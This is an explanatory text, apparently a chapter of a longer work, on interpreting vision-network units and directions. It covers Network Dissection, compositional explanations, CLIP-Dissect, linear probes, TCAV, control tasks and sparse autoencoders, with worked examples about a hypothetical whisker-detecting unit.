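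Labelling pixels by hand takes a lot of work, and it limits the method to images that somebody has labelled. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand labels with a segmentation model, a separate network that predicts which pixels belong to which concept. They also set each unit's threshold so that it fired at 1% of positions instead of 0.5%. They tested VGG-16, a convolutional network, in a version trained on scenes, and scored its units against 1,825 concepts. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of concepts, so they don't show what share of the units received a label.

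One of these units matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09, although the network's training labels named only scenes, such as airfields and hangars. Bau and colleagues checked it on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training. With a single threshold, the unit separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. An IoU that looks poor can therefore belong to a fairly useful detector. (They also removed units to test whether the network uses them.)

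The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its average IoU with human labels was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a unit may score low partly because the model outlined the concept badly. Most of the parts are also coarse. For each of 335 object classes, Bau and colleagues added four "parts" that are the top, bottom, left and right halves of the object. By that count, 1,340 of the 1,452 parts are halves, and a match with a part of a cat could mean only that the unit responds most to the cat's upper half.

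### The cat detector that may detect whiskers

In 2020, researchers sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families, using feature visualisations, photographs that activated each unit, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. In the fifth layer, mixed3b, they noticed that many units' Network Dissection labels differed from the researchers' descriptions. Units that looked like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes were weakly matched to something else, often a whole object that such an early layer seemed unlikely to detect.

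Among them was unit 372, the one mentioned earlier that the researchers think detects whiskers pointing left. Its best match was "cat".

Both findings can be correct, because the method can only assign labels that are in Broden. Broden's animal parts come from the PASCAL-Part dataset, which outlines cats' ears, eyes and paws but not their whiskers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that is missing from Broden. The whisker unit shows that a unit can also score well enough on a wrong label if that label covers the area where the right one would be.

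Suppose the probe dataset has 10,000 images, each 224 pixels square, and a unit fires at 0.5% of positions, or about 2.5 million pixels. Suppose also that 200,000 of those pixels lie on the whiskers and muzzles of 200 cats, and the rest on grass, wires and other thin lines. If the cats cover 2.4 million pixels in total, the IoU for "cat" is 0.2/(2.4 + 2.5 − 0.2), or 0.043, just enough for the unit to count as a cat detector. "Head" seems a closer description, but it scores lower because Broden merges the heads of cats, cows and people into one label. If heads cover 6 million pixels in total and the unit doesn't fire on the other heads, the IoU for "head" is only 0.2/(6 + 2.5 − 0.2), or 0.024. A coarse label for a body part can therefore cause a unit that responds to part of an animal to be matched to the whole animal.

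Adding the label "whiskers" might not correct the error. If each cat's whiskers cover 200 pixels, the dataset has 40,000 whisker pixels. Even a unit that fired on all of them would have an IoU of 40,000/2.5 million, or 0.016, because the threshold makes it fire on so many other pixels. Broden also drops words such as "left" when it merges labels, so whiskers pointing right would lower this unit's IoU.

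The researchers' description is also a hypothesis. They wrote only that the unit appears to detect whiskers, and they spent only a few minutes on many of the units in the survey. Testing the unit on photographs of dogs with clearly visible whiskers would help show whether the description is right.

### Do units respond to ears and muzzles?

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) started with concepts rather than units. They took 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, labelled in PASCAL-Part, and looked for units that detect each part. Their network was a version of AlexNet trained further to locate objects.

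They treated every peak in a unit's activation map as a detection of the part. The receptive field at that peak gives a box, but in late layers the box covers most of the animal, which is far too large for a part such as an ear. So for each pair of unit and part, they trained a small correction that shifts and resizes the box. A detection was correct if the corrected box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a box around the real part. They summarised the results as average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the unit finds most instances of the part and its strongest responses are rarely false alarms.

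The test was generous because it used only crops of the right animal, taken from the network's training images, so a cat-ear unit's score would not fall if the unit also fired on roofs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also searched for the combination of units that worked best for each part. Some results for the last convolutional layer follow.

| Part | Best single unit | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
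| Horse's torso | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Cow's muzzle | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| Cat's ear | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Horse's ear | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Cat's eye | 4.3 | 5.6 |

They counted a part as having a detector if the best combination scored above 30. By that standard, 34 of the 105 parts had one, but cats' ears and cows' muzzles did not. Larger parts tended to score higher (correlation 0.7). When they ignored false alarms and asked only whether a combination found more than half of the instances, 71 parts passed. So many parts had units that responded to them but also to other things.

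Without the correction to the boxes, the average score of the best single units fell from 19.0 to 6.1. The correction arguably gives the units too much credit, since it learns where the part usually lies relative to the peak. A unit that fires on a cat's forehead could pass as an ear detector if the ears are always a little above. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues accept this and count a unit as a detector if it fires at a consistent position relative to the part.

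They also asked people to judge the units directly. For each combination of the 256 units and 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten images with the strongest activations and said whether at least seven showed the unit responding to the same thing. On average, 7% of units responded to part of the object, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, often a colour or texture. The annotators could identify no theme for most units. One unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

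Annotators who looked at each unit's ten strongest images found a matching unit for 59 of the labelled parts, compared with 34 by average precision. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators seeing only those ten images, since a unit may respond to ears in them and to many other things in the next thousand. They suspect that earlier researchers overestimated the number of part detectors for the same reason.

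### Combining labels into formulas

A single concept can't accurately label a unit that fires on both cats and dogs. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore let the label be a formula that combines concepts, such as "(cat OR dog) AND NOT grass". There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. It extends each of the ten best formulas found so far with another concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts.

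"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" matched the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained on scenes, to logical formulas combining up to ten concepts. The average intersection over union (IoU) rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with these formulas. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula for that unit included tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

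Some of this gain was to be expected, because allowing longer formulas only adds options to the search. A formula with ten labels can also fit chance patterns in the images used for the search, so it needs testing on new images. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search does not guarantee finding the best formula.

Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. In 28 cases the labels seemed unrelated but the images had something in common. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" appeared to detect vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The same problem arose with whiskers, but here the unrelated labels at least give a reader a clue to the missing concept.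 Missing labels also make counts of polysemantic units uncertain, since a unit can look polysemantic only because the vocabulary lacks the right word.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that changing the threshold also changes the formula that labels a unit, and that a unit's lowest and highest activations tend to match different kinds of concept. A description of the top 0.5% of activations may therefore leave out much of what a unit responds to.

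La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user type any list of concepts, which a segmentation model that accepts free text then marks in the images. The search builds formulas of up to three concepts, separately for five ranges of each unit's activation. If a label looks wrong, the user can add a concept and run the search again. For example, one unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but the original list had no such concept and the formula consisted of words like "trade name" and "brand". After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the formula included them and its IoU rose. The search discards an added concept that overlaps poorly with the unit's activation, so the user can't force a label on a unit.

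The main test used a bird classifier trained on the Caltech-UCSD photographs, which came without the pixel outlines that this method needs. Running the classifier on scenes that people had already outlined matched its units to concepts such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33. With bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts, the average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for the outlined scenes. In a study with 100 participants, the labels from the bird list scored 4.30 out of 5 for relevance to the task, compared with 1.51 for those from the scenes.

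Participants scored a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary higher on alignment, meaning whether the concepts appear where the unit fires. Its labels were often as general as "bird", which is hard to dispute when the photograph shows a bird. Free text also has limits. La Rosa and Gilpin note that current segmentation models handle patterns poorly, which makes it harder to find a unit that detects a striped belly.

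### Matching words to whole images

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) matches a unit to a word without using outlines. It relies on CLIP, which can score how well any text fits any image. The method starts with a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. The method also reduces the unit's activation map for each image to one number, usually the average. It then picks the word whose high scores best coincide with the unit's high activations, adjusting for words that fit nearly every image.

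Oikarinen and Weng used this method to label all the units in five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes. They checked the labels in the final layer, where each unit corresponds to a known class, and found them more accurate than those from earlier methods.

However, because the method works with whole images, it discards where in the image the unit fires. La Rosa and Gilpin class such methods as measuring correlation and regard them as a complement to methods that compare locations. A close-up of a cat is likely to score highly for "whiskers", "cat" and "kitten", so the best word for unit 372 could depend on small differences between CLIP's scores. Knowing where the unit fires would at least rule out parts of the cat far from the whiskers, such as the tail.

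### Checking the label on new images

All these methods choose the label that fits best on one set of images. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, added a second stage that can reject the chosen label. They studied the 64 units of a late layer in a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene.

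In one study, researchers collected the images that raised each unit to at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that left it at 20% or less. People had already listed the objects in these images. Using these lists, a reasoning program searched about 2 million Wikipedia categories for one that covered the first group and excluded the second, a technique called concept induction. For one unit, the program returned "crosswalk", which sorted 99.4% of the images correctly.

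Dalal and colleagues next searched Google Images for each label and ran the new pictures through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures raised the unit's activation to at least 80% of its maximum. For "crosswalk", the threshold was an activation of 8.72, and they report that 165 of 186 pictures (88.7%) reached it. They confirmed a label for 20 of the 64 units.

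The second stage is necessary because a close fit on the original images is easy to find among 2 million categories. Every active unit had a label that fitted more than 96% of those images. The rejected label "plank and casserole" had a fit of 99.8%, but its unit activated in fewer than 4% of the new pictures. The unit for "dishcloth and toaster", also rejected, activated in 16%.

The 80% rule doesn't account for how often the unit activates for other pictures. The label "building" passed with 89%, but pictures retrieved for other labels activated the same unit 72% of the time. In a later comparison on held-out pictures, "building" was the only one of the 20 confirmed labels whose pictures did not activate the unit significantly more than other pictures did.

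The paper also reports that 91% of 47 held-out crosswalk pictures reached an activation of 8.72 and that the median activation for the same pictures was 4.13, but these cannot both be true. The percentages and medians throughout the results would be consistent if "activated" meant any activation above zero, a much weaker standard than the stated one. The finding that crosswalk pictures activate the unit more than others still holds, because that comparison used the activations themselves, but the list of 20 confirmed labels may not be reliable.

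New pictures can also bring the old confounds with them, since an image search for "whiskers" would probably return mostly close-ups of cats.

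## What if the concept is spread over many units?

A layer can contain enough information to tell whether a photograph shows whiskers even if no single unit detects them. Several units may each respond partly to whiskers and partly to other things. Researchers then look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, and use labelled photographs to set the weights.

### Learning a direction from examples

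The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Collect photographs with visible whiskers (the positives) and without them (the negatives), and set some of each aside for testing.

2. Run them all through the network and record the activations of one layer.

3. Fit a linear classifier. This finds one weight per unit, plus a constant, so that v · z + b is above zero for the positives and below zero for the negatives. Here z is the list of activations, v the list of weights and b the constant.

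4. Keep v as the direction for "whiskers", usually scaled to length 1, and check it on the photographs set aside.

According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to see how well a network's own classes could be separated at each layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to any concept for which a user can supply examples, and called the resulting direction a concept activation vector (CAV).

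Suppose a layer has two units. Unit A responds to thin lines of any kind, and unit B responds to grass.

| Photograph | Whiskers visible | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa, facing the camera | Yes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cat in long grass, facing the camera | Yes | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Cat on a sofa, muzzle covered | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat in long grass, muzzle covered | No | 5 | 5 | 0 |

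No threshold on unit A alone separates the photographs with visible whiskers from those without, because A's activation is 5 for the cat in the grass with covered whiskers and only 3 for the cat on the sofa with visible ones. Unit B's activation is the same with and without whiskers. But A − B is 2 for both photographs with visible whiskers and 0 for the other two, so weights of (1, −1) and a threshold of 1 classify all four correctly. Subtracting B cancels the part of A's activation that comes from grass. B's weight is therefore as large in magnitude as A's even though B doesn't respond to whiskers, so a large weight isn't evidence that a unit responds to the concept.

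A simpler method subtracts the negatives' average activations from the positives'. Here the averages are (3, 3) and (5, 3), so the difference is (2, 0), which is unit A alone. This direction matches the effect of whiskers on the layer, since uncovering them raises A by 2 and leaves B unchanged, but it is worse than the classifier's direction for detecting whiskers in a photograph. *ConEx* (2026) uses this method and cites earlier evidence that it is more robust to small disturbances than a classifier's weights. In practice the two methods can perform similarly. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) compared them on 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet-50. The classifiers were right on 83% of new photographs and the differences of averages on 80%.

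### How much does a combination add?

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi's method Net2Vec (2018) compares a learned combination of units with the best single unit. To locate a concept, it applies Network Dissection's threshold to each unit's activation map, then adds the maps using learned weights. To decide whether an image contains the concept, it uses one number per unit for the whole image.

Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* reports results for AlexNet on 682 concepts with outlines and 1,189 with image labels. The largest gains from combining units were 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in classification accuracy. Guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.5, so a gain of 0.5 means going from guesswork to nearly perfect. However, the IoU comparison used the training images, where extra weights have an advantage. For cats' ears, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had found only a small gain.

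Average classification accuracy levelled off at about 40 to 50 units, so most concepts needed more than one unit but not the whole layer. For some concepts, including birds and cows, localization was most accurate with a few units and got slightly worse as more were added, probably because the extra weights overfitted the training images.

The combination did worse than the best single unit for a fair number of concepts. Most of these concepts were small, covering around 1% of the image, or had few examples. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has a grid of only 13 by 13 positions, so 1% of the image is less than two positions. Whiskers would probably have the same problem.

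Fong and Vedaldi's results also show why cats and dogs are hard to separate with one unit. In that last layer, unit 130 had an IoU of 0.26 for cats and 0.15 for dogs, while unit 176 had 0.17 for cats, 0.19 for dogs and 0.20 for sheep. Neither unit separates cats from dogs well alone, but a classifier could combine them by giving unit 130 a positive weight and unit 176 a negative one.

### Does the class score depend on the direction?

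A probe shows that a direction can separate photographs. Kim and colleagues also wanted to know whether the network's answer is sensitive to that direction, and their method is called TCAV, for "testing with CAVs". It starts from the class score, the number the network computes for a class such as "cat" before choosing an answer. For an image x, the method measures how the score changes if the layer's activations move a tiny distance ε along the direction v:

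S(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the class score. The gradient ∇h gives how fast the score changes as each unit's activation changes.

In the two-unit example, the direction (1, −1) scaled to length 1 is (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the cat score in one cat photograph rises by 0.5 per unit of A and 0.1 per unit of B. Then S = 0.71 × 0.5 − 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.28, so a step along the direction raises the cat score. In another photograph the figures might be 0.2 and 0.6, giving S = −0.28. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive, so if S is positive for 80 of 100 cat photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

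The result for the second photograph also depends on the method used to find the direction. With the difference of averages, the direction is (1, 0) and S is +0.2 instead of −0.28.

Even two random sets of images produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same positives and a new random set of negatives each time. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In later descriptions, such as the one in *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024), the test compares the concept's scores with those of random directions. In InceptionV1, the "dotted" concept got a high score for zebras at one layer but failed the test, while "striped" passed.

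The test has two limits. First, with 500 runs, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. Second, all the runs share the same positives, so any confound in those photographs affects every run. If every whiskered cat sits on a sofa, for example, using 500 different sets of negatives won't remove the effect of the sofas.

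Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they could work out the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Then they removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. For cabs, the networks relied mostly on the picture, and for cucumbers it depended on the network. The TCAV scores closely matched both results. This is good evidence for the method, although a caption is much easier to separate from a picture of a cab than whiskers are from a cat.

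A TCAV score of 0.8 for whiskers and cats means that, at this layer, a tiny step along the direction would raise the cat score in 80% of the cat photographs. The size of the rise doesn't count, so a negligible rise in every photograph gives a TCAV score of 1. The TCAV score also doesn't show that the direction changes any of the network's answers. Showing that would take a larger intervention, such as removing the direction from the layer. The name "whiskers" comes entirely from the photographs the user supplied.

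A direction's effect on the scores of other classes can help show whether it represents the concept it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues learned a direction for "dog" in ResNet-50 and computed its effect on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A step along it raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and those of most other classes about half the time, though scores for primates also rose. A direction that only separated outdoor from indoor photographs would probably have raised the scores of many other classes. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing more than one layer, because directions learned for the same concept in different layers can affect the output differently.

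### Information the network may not use

A probe can accurately read out information that the network never learned to extract, because even random weights preserve information from the image. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained probes on untrained networks, using generated images of coloured, textured shapes. Probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. On a second set of images, in which small letters formed a large one, probes identified either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

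Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to recognise just one of the properties. The others became harder to decode, but probes could still decode them above chance, even though they were useless for the task. So a probe for whiskers could succeed on a network that tells cats from dogs by their fur. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language models can also encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

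Training has a larger effect in newer models. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) used probes to predict the positions of four people and two animals in cartoon scenes. With DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, the probes explained 88% of the variation in position. With an untrained copy, they explained 41% for people and 17% for animals, and better tuning of the probe raised the overall figure to 66%. A probe's accuracy for "whiskers" therefore needs to be compared with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network.

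The same team also reversed the prediction and found that the positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained DINOv3's activations and 2% in the untrained one's. So the positions are easy to read but account for a small part of what the layer represents. In larger versions of DINOv3, the probes did better but the positions explained a smaller share of the variation. The network may still use the information, but a successful probe doesn't necessarily show how the layer is organised.

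### Control tasks

A probe may also fit its training labels when the network doesn't represent the concept. With 50 positives, 50 negatives and thousands of activations per image, a linear classifier can nearly always find weights that fit the labels, even if they are random. Only accuracy on new photographs is therefore evidence that the probe has found the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, for example, got a perfect fit on the training photographs for all 148 of their concepts.

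Even testing a probe on new examples can mislead if they resemble the old ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from a language model. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

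| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good, but the second can memorise almost anything. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes their higher selectivity as a general tendency. But the control score also depends on what the layer makes easy to memorise, since *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the score dropped substantially when the language model was untrained.

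To check a probe for whiskers, a researcher could give each cat a random label that applies to all its photographs, train the probe to predict the labels from some of each cat's photographs, and test it on the rest. High accuracy would mean that the probe can recognise particular cats, so it might have memorised which cats in the collection have visible whiskers.

A control task guards against memorising but not against confounds, so high selectivity is weaker evidence that a layer encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. A probe that responds to cats' faces, for example, could score well on "whiskers" and badly on random labels, and so look highly selective.

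### Directions that represent something else

Confounds are the more serious problem for photographs. Kim and colleagues noticed one when they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a direction for "CEO". The top three showed pinstripes, like those on a business suit.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can detect a concept when it is trained only on confounds. They trained a classifier for a concept such as "horse" and collected 50 photographs that it wrongly classified as containing horses. They then trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from other photographs without horses. Across 148 concepts, the second classifiers detected the concept with 74% accuracy, even though their training data contained no examples of it, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers. The directions learned by the two kinds of classifier had an average cosine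 similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Part of this similarity is expected, because the first classifier's errors were used to train the second. Some of the false positives may also have been animals that look like horses.

In their other, more direct test, they replaced the background of each test photograph with a random image that did not contain the concept. The ordinary classifiers' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to guessing. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural and might confuse even a good detector, so the fall may exaggerate the problem. However, the accuracy of directions fitted to the outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59%. Those directions were much less accurate on the original photographs, and no method scored above 61% on the altered ones.

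Differences of averages are especially vulnerable to confounds. If 99 of 100 whiskered cats are on sofas, the one cat on a lawn hardly changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its weights to classify that cat correctly. In the comparison by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, more training photographs improved the classifiers but not the differences of averages.

A direction can also encode position. Some of their directions for "building" relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign of sky. Nicolson and colleagues showed that positive examples with stripes always on the left can produce a direction for "stripes on the left". Using the same weight for a channel at every position reduces this problem, and it raised the classifiers' accuracy from 83% to 85%.

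### Choosing the positives and negatives

The negatives determine which differences the classifier can use. In the two-unit example, suppose the only positive is the cat facing the camera in the grass, and the only negative is the covered cat on the sofa. Subtracting the negative's activations from the positive's gives the direction (6, 4). The covered cat in the grass scores 6 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 50 on this direction, while the whiskered cat on the sofa scores 22, so the direction meant to detect whiskers mostly detects grass.

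Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, reach the same conclusion mathematically, showing that a direction can depend strongly on the negative examples, which researchers often choose rather arbitrarily. Nicolson and colleagues found that changing the negative examples substantially changed what a direction meant in a network that diagnoses skin cancer.

| Negatives for "whiskers" | What else the direction may pick up |
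|---|---|
| Random photographs | Any sign of a cat, a close-up or a living room |
| Dogs whose whiskers hardly show | Any difference between cats and dogs |
| Cats with their muzzles turned away or covered | The pose, or whatever covers the muzzle |
| The same photographs with the whiskers painted out | Traces of the editing |

Matched negatives, as in the last two rows, differ from the positives as little as possible. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise recommends that positives and negatives usually come from the same class when finding the direction of a confound, so that the direction doesn't also pick up the features that define the class. *ConEx* takes its negatives from image regions that show other concepts. For whiskers, these could be a cat's ears and paws, which would at least stop the classifier from treating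 every part of a cat as whiskers.

Careful choice reduces a probe's reliance on features other than the intended concept, but doesn't eliminate it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) constructed a case that was as favourable as possible for learning only the intended concept, and the probe still gave some weight to other features.

A researcher can also test the direction on species that were absent from training, for example by learning it from cats with visible and hidden whiskers and then trying it on dogs, seals and rats. The test also needs photographs of these animals with their whiskers hidden, because otherwise a direction that responds to any animal's face would pass. Hermann and Lampinen included a similar check in their experiments, for example by testing colour recognition on shapes that the network had not seen in training.

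Two studies from 2026 suggest that some directions carry over to unfamiliar images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) derived directions for six colours from drawings of a single shape, using one exact shade of each colour. Adding these directions to a model's activations, known as steering, changed the colours that three models perceived in natural photographs, with at least 84.7% accuracy. However, colour is an easy case, since even an untrained network preserves it.

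Kutluozen and colleagues trained their position probes on one drawing style and tested them on another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. For the animals alone, the trained network kept a correlation of about 0.76 and the untrained one had none. But the predicted values were so far off in scale that the team had to recalibrate them on half of the new images, and even then they explained only 16% to 31% of the variation. A whisker direction learned from cats might therefore rank photographs of seals correctly and still put nearly all of them on the same side of the old threshold. The researcher could set a new threshold for seals, using photographs she excludes from the final score.

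## Do sparse autoencoders give better candidates than neurons?

Unlike a probe, which needs photographs that people have labelled for a concept such as whiskers, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few active entries from a long list. Each entry, called a latent, corresponds to one direction in the layer. A researcher with a hypothesis about whiskers can search the latents as she would search the layer's units, hoping that they match single concepts more closely than the units do.

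### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be a layer's activations for one image. The autoencoder computes an activation for each latent, collected in z, and then reconstructs x from them:

z = σ(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

E holds one set of weights per latent, D holds each latent's direction, and b is a list of constants. The function σ, for example ReLU, turns many of the entries into zero. Training looks for values of E, D and b that make the following loss small:

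loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the latents, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Other versions limit activity differently. TopK keeps the K largest latent values for each image and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of images, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders learn nested lists of latents, in which the shorter lists also have to reconstruct the activations.

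Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three latents: whiskers with direction (1, 0), wheels with (0, 1) and grass with (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that E uses the same directions as D and that b is zero. An image with activations (3, 4) gives readings of 3 for whiskers, 4 for wheels and 5 for grass. With K = 1, the autoencoder keeps only grass, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. But 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) is also (3, 4), so the image may show a cat beside a car with no grass.

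Such exact coincidences are less likely in a layer with hundreds of units. But the training loss rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features, and it doesn't measure whether those features match concepts that people can name.

### Searching the list for a striped belly

To look for a striped-belly detector, a researcher runs labelled bird photographs through the model and the autoencoder, notes which latents fire on each one, and compares the firings with the labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, count a latent as firing if its activation is above zero. They score the match with F1:

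F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

Here h is the number of hits (the latent fires and the belly is striped), f the number of false alarms and m the number of misses. A perfect match scores 1.

The best single latent may match a concept poorly because of feature splitting, where one concept is spread over several latents. In Klotz and colleagues' example, one latent responds to stripes and another to the belly region, so neither matches "striped belly" well. Splitting can also follow the kind of bird, with one latent for striped bellies on sparrows and another for those on woodpeckers. A related problem is absorption, where a general latent fails to fire in some cases that more specialised latents cover. For example, a whisker latent might not fire for Siamese cats because a "Siamese cat" latent already covers their whiskers.

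Klotz and colleagues therefore also match each label to a small group of latents, which counts as firing if any member fires. Finding the best possible group would take too long, so they build it greedily:

1. Mark all photographs with the label as unexplained.

2. Add the latent whose firings best match the unexplained photographs.

3. Remove the photographs on which it fires from the unexplained set.

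4. Repeat until a new latent no longer raises the F1 of the whole group, or the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

The recommended score for step 2 is F0.5, a variant of F1 equal to 1.25h / (1.25h + f + 0.25m). It penalises false alarms more than misses, because a later latent can make up for a miss but can't cancel a false alarm.

Suppose there are ten photographs, and only numbers 1 to 4 show a striped belly.

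| Latent | Fires on | F1 | F0.5 | F0.5 once 1 and 2 are explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 to 7 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

A search for the single latent with the highest F1 would pick C, which has three false alarms. The greedy search picks A and then B. Together they fire on photographs 1 to 5, with an F1 of 0.89.

This works when a concept has split by kind of bird, but not for the split into stripes and belly, because a group containing both latents would fire on every visible belly, striped or plain. (The paper's formula for the overall score prints "and" where the algorithm uses "or", but its other formulas use "or".) Requiring both latents to fire wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a bird with striped wings and a plain belly could activate both. Similarly, in the paper's results, three of the four images that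 most strongly activated the group for "orange upperparts" showed birds whose orange was on the underparts.

A longer list of candidates also offers more chances of a lucky match. To measure this, Klotz and colleagues matched labels to the latents of an autoencoder with random weights, and the scores rose steadily as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096. They subtracted this baseline from the scores of trained autoencoders of the same size. The baseline still uses activations from a trained vision model, so it doesn't show how much of a match is due to the vision model's training.

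### Editing one attribute of a bird

A latent matched to "striped belly" may instead respond to the species or the background. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues built synCUB, a set of matched image pairs based on the Caltech-UCSD bird photographs. They gave an image generator, Flux2, a photograph of a bird and a reference photograph showing the desired attribute, and instructed it to change only that attribute. One pair might show the same bird in the same pose, first with a plain belly and then with a striped one.

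Flux2 produced 3,063 pairs. A classifier flagged 54% of them for review, and the researchers rejected 130, leaving 2,933 pairs that cover 43 attributes. When they rechecked a sample without knowing which pairs the classifier had flagged, they rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the others, so about a tenth of the unreviewed pairs may be faulty. People checked all 2,534 pairs in a second set, synCOCO, for which Flux2 removed one kind of object from each everyday scene.

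The score for these pairs, called TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents respond in the right direction:

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Δadd is the average change in firing for the group matched to the added attribute, and Δrem is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose 100 photographs of birds with plain bellies are edited to give the birds striped bellies. If the "striped" group fires on 10 of the original photographs and 60 of the edited ones, Δadd is 0.5. If the "plain" group goes from 70 to 40, Δrem is −0.3, and the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The maximum score is 2. Random switching on and off tends to give a score near 0 because the changes cancel out. For synCOCO, where nothing is added, Δadd is set to 0 and the maximum is 1.

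### Do longer lists give better detectors?

Klotz and colleagues tested the four types of autoencoder on CLIP and on DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. They used each model's final summary of the whole image, so the latents in these tests aren't tied to locations in the image.

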